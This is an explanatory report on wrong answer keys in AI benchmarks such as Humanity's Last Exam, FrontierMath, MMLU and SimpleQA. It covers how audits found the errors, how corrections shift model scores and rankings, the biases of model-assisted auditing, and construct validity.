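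85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions.

The true number of wrong keys is probably higher, because experts and models tend to catch the same obvious mistakes, and this overlap lowers the estimate. The estimate also assumes that MMLU-Redux's experts had reviewed all 5,406 questions. Either way, the rate is well below 6.49%, mostly because MMLU-Redux counted other faults besides wrong keys.

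### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard academic questions written by expert contributors. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Contributors had to write questions that leading models got wrong.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its own agent on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed mistakes in the answer key. Using expert review and an AI-backed literature search, it concluded that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only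 a few minutes on each question and that a full accuracy check wasn't required. FutureHouse also blames the incentive to write questions that stump models. Like any difficulty filter, this incentive favours questions with wrong gold answers.

Scale AI had already offered a bounty to anyone who reported a major error in the questions. After FutureHouse's report, the builders ran their own expert checks and revised their paper to give an error rate of 18% for a similar group of subjects. When they counted a question as wrong if even one expert objected, the rate on the same questions rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Most of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object for a question to count as wrong.

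The largest audit came from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-checked all 2,500 questions in two stages:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then decided. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound. Of the 2,500, 668 passed.
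2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable, and models suggested more. In-house experts chose or combined the repairs. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

The remaining 689 are "uncertain", because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them. The 73% of HLE questions outside the 668 include every doubtful case, and many of the revised questions had a flaw only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The 73% is therefore not the share of HLE that was faulty.

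A better estimate, based on model scores, is that about a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change to the question or the answer. Zhai and colleagues report each model's gain on the whole text-only benchmark and on the revised questions whose wording or answer had changed. Only the changed questions can raise the overall score, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%. The result is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. This estimate leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions.

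| Model | HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

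Some of the changes only corrected garbled notation, which was the main fault in the wording of computer science questions. Among faulty answers, though, the most common fault in every subject was that the answer was wrong. In one medical question, the key gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that had paralysed an eye nerve. The models were also less confident on questions with faulty wording. Their stated confidence on these questions rose by 2 to 11 points after the repairs, so low confidence may help auditors find unclear questions.

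### SimpleQA and BrowseComp

SimpleQA's builders estimated its error rate at about 3%. Google researchers later published SimpleQA Verified (2025), which keeps 1,000 of the 4,326 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and dealt with conflicts between sources. They dropped most of the other questions for reasons unrelated to wrong answers, so the 77% cut doesn't indicate the error rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new set, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google had an obvious interest in how it edited a rival's benchmark, but the questions are public and anyone can check them.

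BrowseComp is OpenAI's set of very hard web-search questions. BrowseComp-Plus (2025) pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of web pages, so that researchers can compare search programs on the same material. People checked whether the collected pages supported the answers, and 830 of 1,005 questions passed. The 17% that failed are not all errors in BrowseComp's answer key, because a question also fails if its answer is right but the evidence is incomplete or the page that proved it has disappeared. This check is stricter than comparing two people's answers, because two people can agree by luck, but a question with missing evidence still fails.

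### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. The problems are original and typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a peer review in which expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Even so, second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20.

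In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The finished audit in June found errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

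Errors were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest tier, as in the others, but they were harder to repair. Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the rest.

The early estimate of one in 20 came from a random subsample taken before the set was complete, while the 42% came from an AI-assisted audit of every problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and their small size may be why the first reviewers missed so many.

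All but 12 of the problems are private, to keep them out of training data, so very few people can spot mistakes, which probably delayed their discovery. One of the first public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense as written, and Epoch fixed it after an outside reader pointed it out.

### Expertise or checking

The benchmarks that experts wrote have far higher measured error rates than those written by ordinary paid annotators.

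| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Questions checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Paid annotators | 1,000 | About 3% |
| MMLU | Existing exams | 5,406, by unanimous models | At least 1.2% wrong keys |
| HLE (FutureHouse) | Academic experts | Text-only biology and chemistry | 29% |
| HLE (Zhai and colleagues) | Academic experts | All 2,500 | About a quarter of text-only questions changed |
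| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | Mathematicians | All 350 | 42% |

Comparing experts' errors with crowd workers' is unfair to the experts because their questions are harder. An annotator can look up the year of an award in two minutes, whereas a mathematician can make a mistake at any step of a proof that takes a day. A FrontierMath problem written by a crowd worker would almost certainly have been wrong. Zhai and colleagues also counted faults such as garbled notation.

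The figures suggest that using experts doesn't remove the need for a second, independent answer. SimpleQA's validators answered each question without seeing the first answer, and a question was removed if the answers didn't match. HLE's reviewers had a few minutes per question, which is too little time to solve a research-level problem. FrontierMath's reviewers checked for correctness, but when a problem takes days to solve, they would have had a strong reason to follow the writer's solution instead of finding their own. A reviewer who does that can easily miss that the problem leaves out an assumption, because the solution already includes it.

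Checks therefore seem to matter most when the checker works out the answer independently, which builders are least able to arrange for the hardest questions. No experiment has compared reviewers who solved a set of expert-written questions with reviewers who only read the solutions to the same questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Strong models have only recently made it easy to re-solve a benchmark's problems as a check on its answer key. In November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so a model's disagreement with the key was not useful evidence of an error. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. Models became useful for finding FrontierMath's errors at about the same time as they came close to solving it.

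### What corrections do to scores and rankings

Corrections usually raise every model's score and leave the order much as it was. On HLE, the seven models kept their order, except that the corrections broke a tie, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. FrontierMath's rankings were similar before and after. On the medical benchmark, removing 125 flagged questions raised scores by two to three points. Among the 12 models tested, the order changed only between two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

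Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, are flawed, and that fixing them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Corrections are most likely to change the ranking on old, nearly solved benchmarks like GSM8K, because the models' scores are so close.

Corrections also leave a benchmark with more than one version. A score on the original FrontierMath can't be compared with a score on the new one, and a company that quotes "HLE" could mean either of two tests with results about nine points apart. MisleadQA's builders avoided this by leaving the release unchanged, including the one question they knew was faulty. That is reasonable when one question in 150 is faulty, but it would be a poor choice for HLE.

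### When models lead the audit

Models may disagree with an answer key because the key is wrong or because they share a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers across questions lowered the figure to 26–27%. Some of the excess agreement comes from wrong keys, which make two correct models appear to share an error, but models also make the same mistakes.

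Models can also all agree on a wrong answer. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search company filings for a type of loan condition. About one in 20 of the filings that all four marked as lacking the condition did contain it. All 16 misses that Gun examined came from something the models shared, such as the excerpt they read or the wording of the prompt, so adding a fifth model with the same instructions would not have helped.

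How far to trust models that agree on an answer depends on how hard the questions are for them. On MMLU, a mostly undergraduate-level test, the answer shared by all 12 models was right in 61 of 63 settled cases. The medical audit looked at 94 questions that no model had solved and on which at least eight of 12 gave the same answer. The auditor's objection to the answer key stood for 59 of these, but the models' agreement was not enough to overturn the key on the other 35.

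That audit included useful precautions. Claude saw the question, the options and the key, but not the other models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer was then told to defend the key, and an objection counted only if that reviewer rejected the key too. But the second reviewer's own answer matched the other models' on 45 questions, and the audit cannot show how often those shared answers were correct. The flagged questions are public so that clinicians can settle them.

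Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to people and treated models' results as a warning sign instead of proof, but their repair procedure is still more exposed to bias. The prompt for the model that proposed corrections included earlier models' responses to the question, so a popular wrong answer could easily have become a candidate for the new key. The gains of 30 to 40 points on changed questions could come from good repairs, or from an audit that adopted the models' answers. Qwen3-Max, which their own company makes, gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of the seven models. This is some evidence that the audit didn't favour Qwen, but it is no evidence against a bias towards models in general.

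Auditing only the questions where a model's answer differs from the answer key favours the model, even if every correction is right. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. A model answers 855 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50 faulty questions, it gives the true answer to 36, repeats the key's mistake on 10 and makes a different mistake on four. The audit would miss the 10 repeated mistakes and still count them as correct, so the model would score 90.1% instead of 89.1%.

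| Audit | Questions scored as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 855 + 10 | 86.5% |
| Disputed questions only | 855 + 10 + 36 | 90.1% |
| Every question | 855 + 36 | 89.1% |

Reviewers who check only disputed questions restore credit for the 36 correct answers that were marked wrong but miss the 10 wrong answers that were marked correct. This leaves the model's score one percentage point too high. A human baseline would need the same review for a fair comparison. The simplest protection is to check a sample of the questions that every model was marked as getting right, as the BioEVAL and medical audits did.

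### Whether the questions measure what they claim to

A benchmark can have a perfect answer key and still not measure the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied this problem of construct validity in *Measuring What Matters*. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, that the papers didn't define clearly, so a reader can't tell whether the questions test it. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models, so a lead of a point or two in the others may be due to chance.

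Their eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, choosing questions that represent it, and reporting uncertainty. Their sample covers only leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, and those benchmarks may well be worse.

A benchmark that reuses exam questions can be a poor measure of ability even if its answer key is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well the model handles harder numbers. Checking the answers would not reveal this problem.
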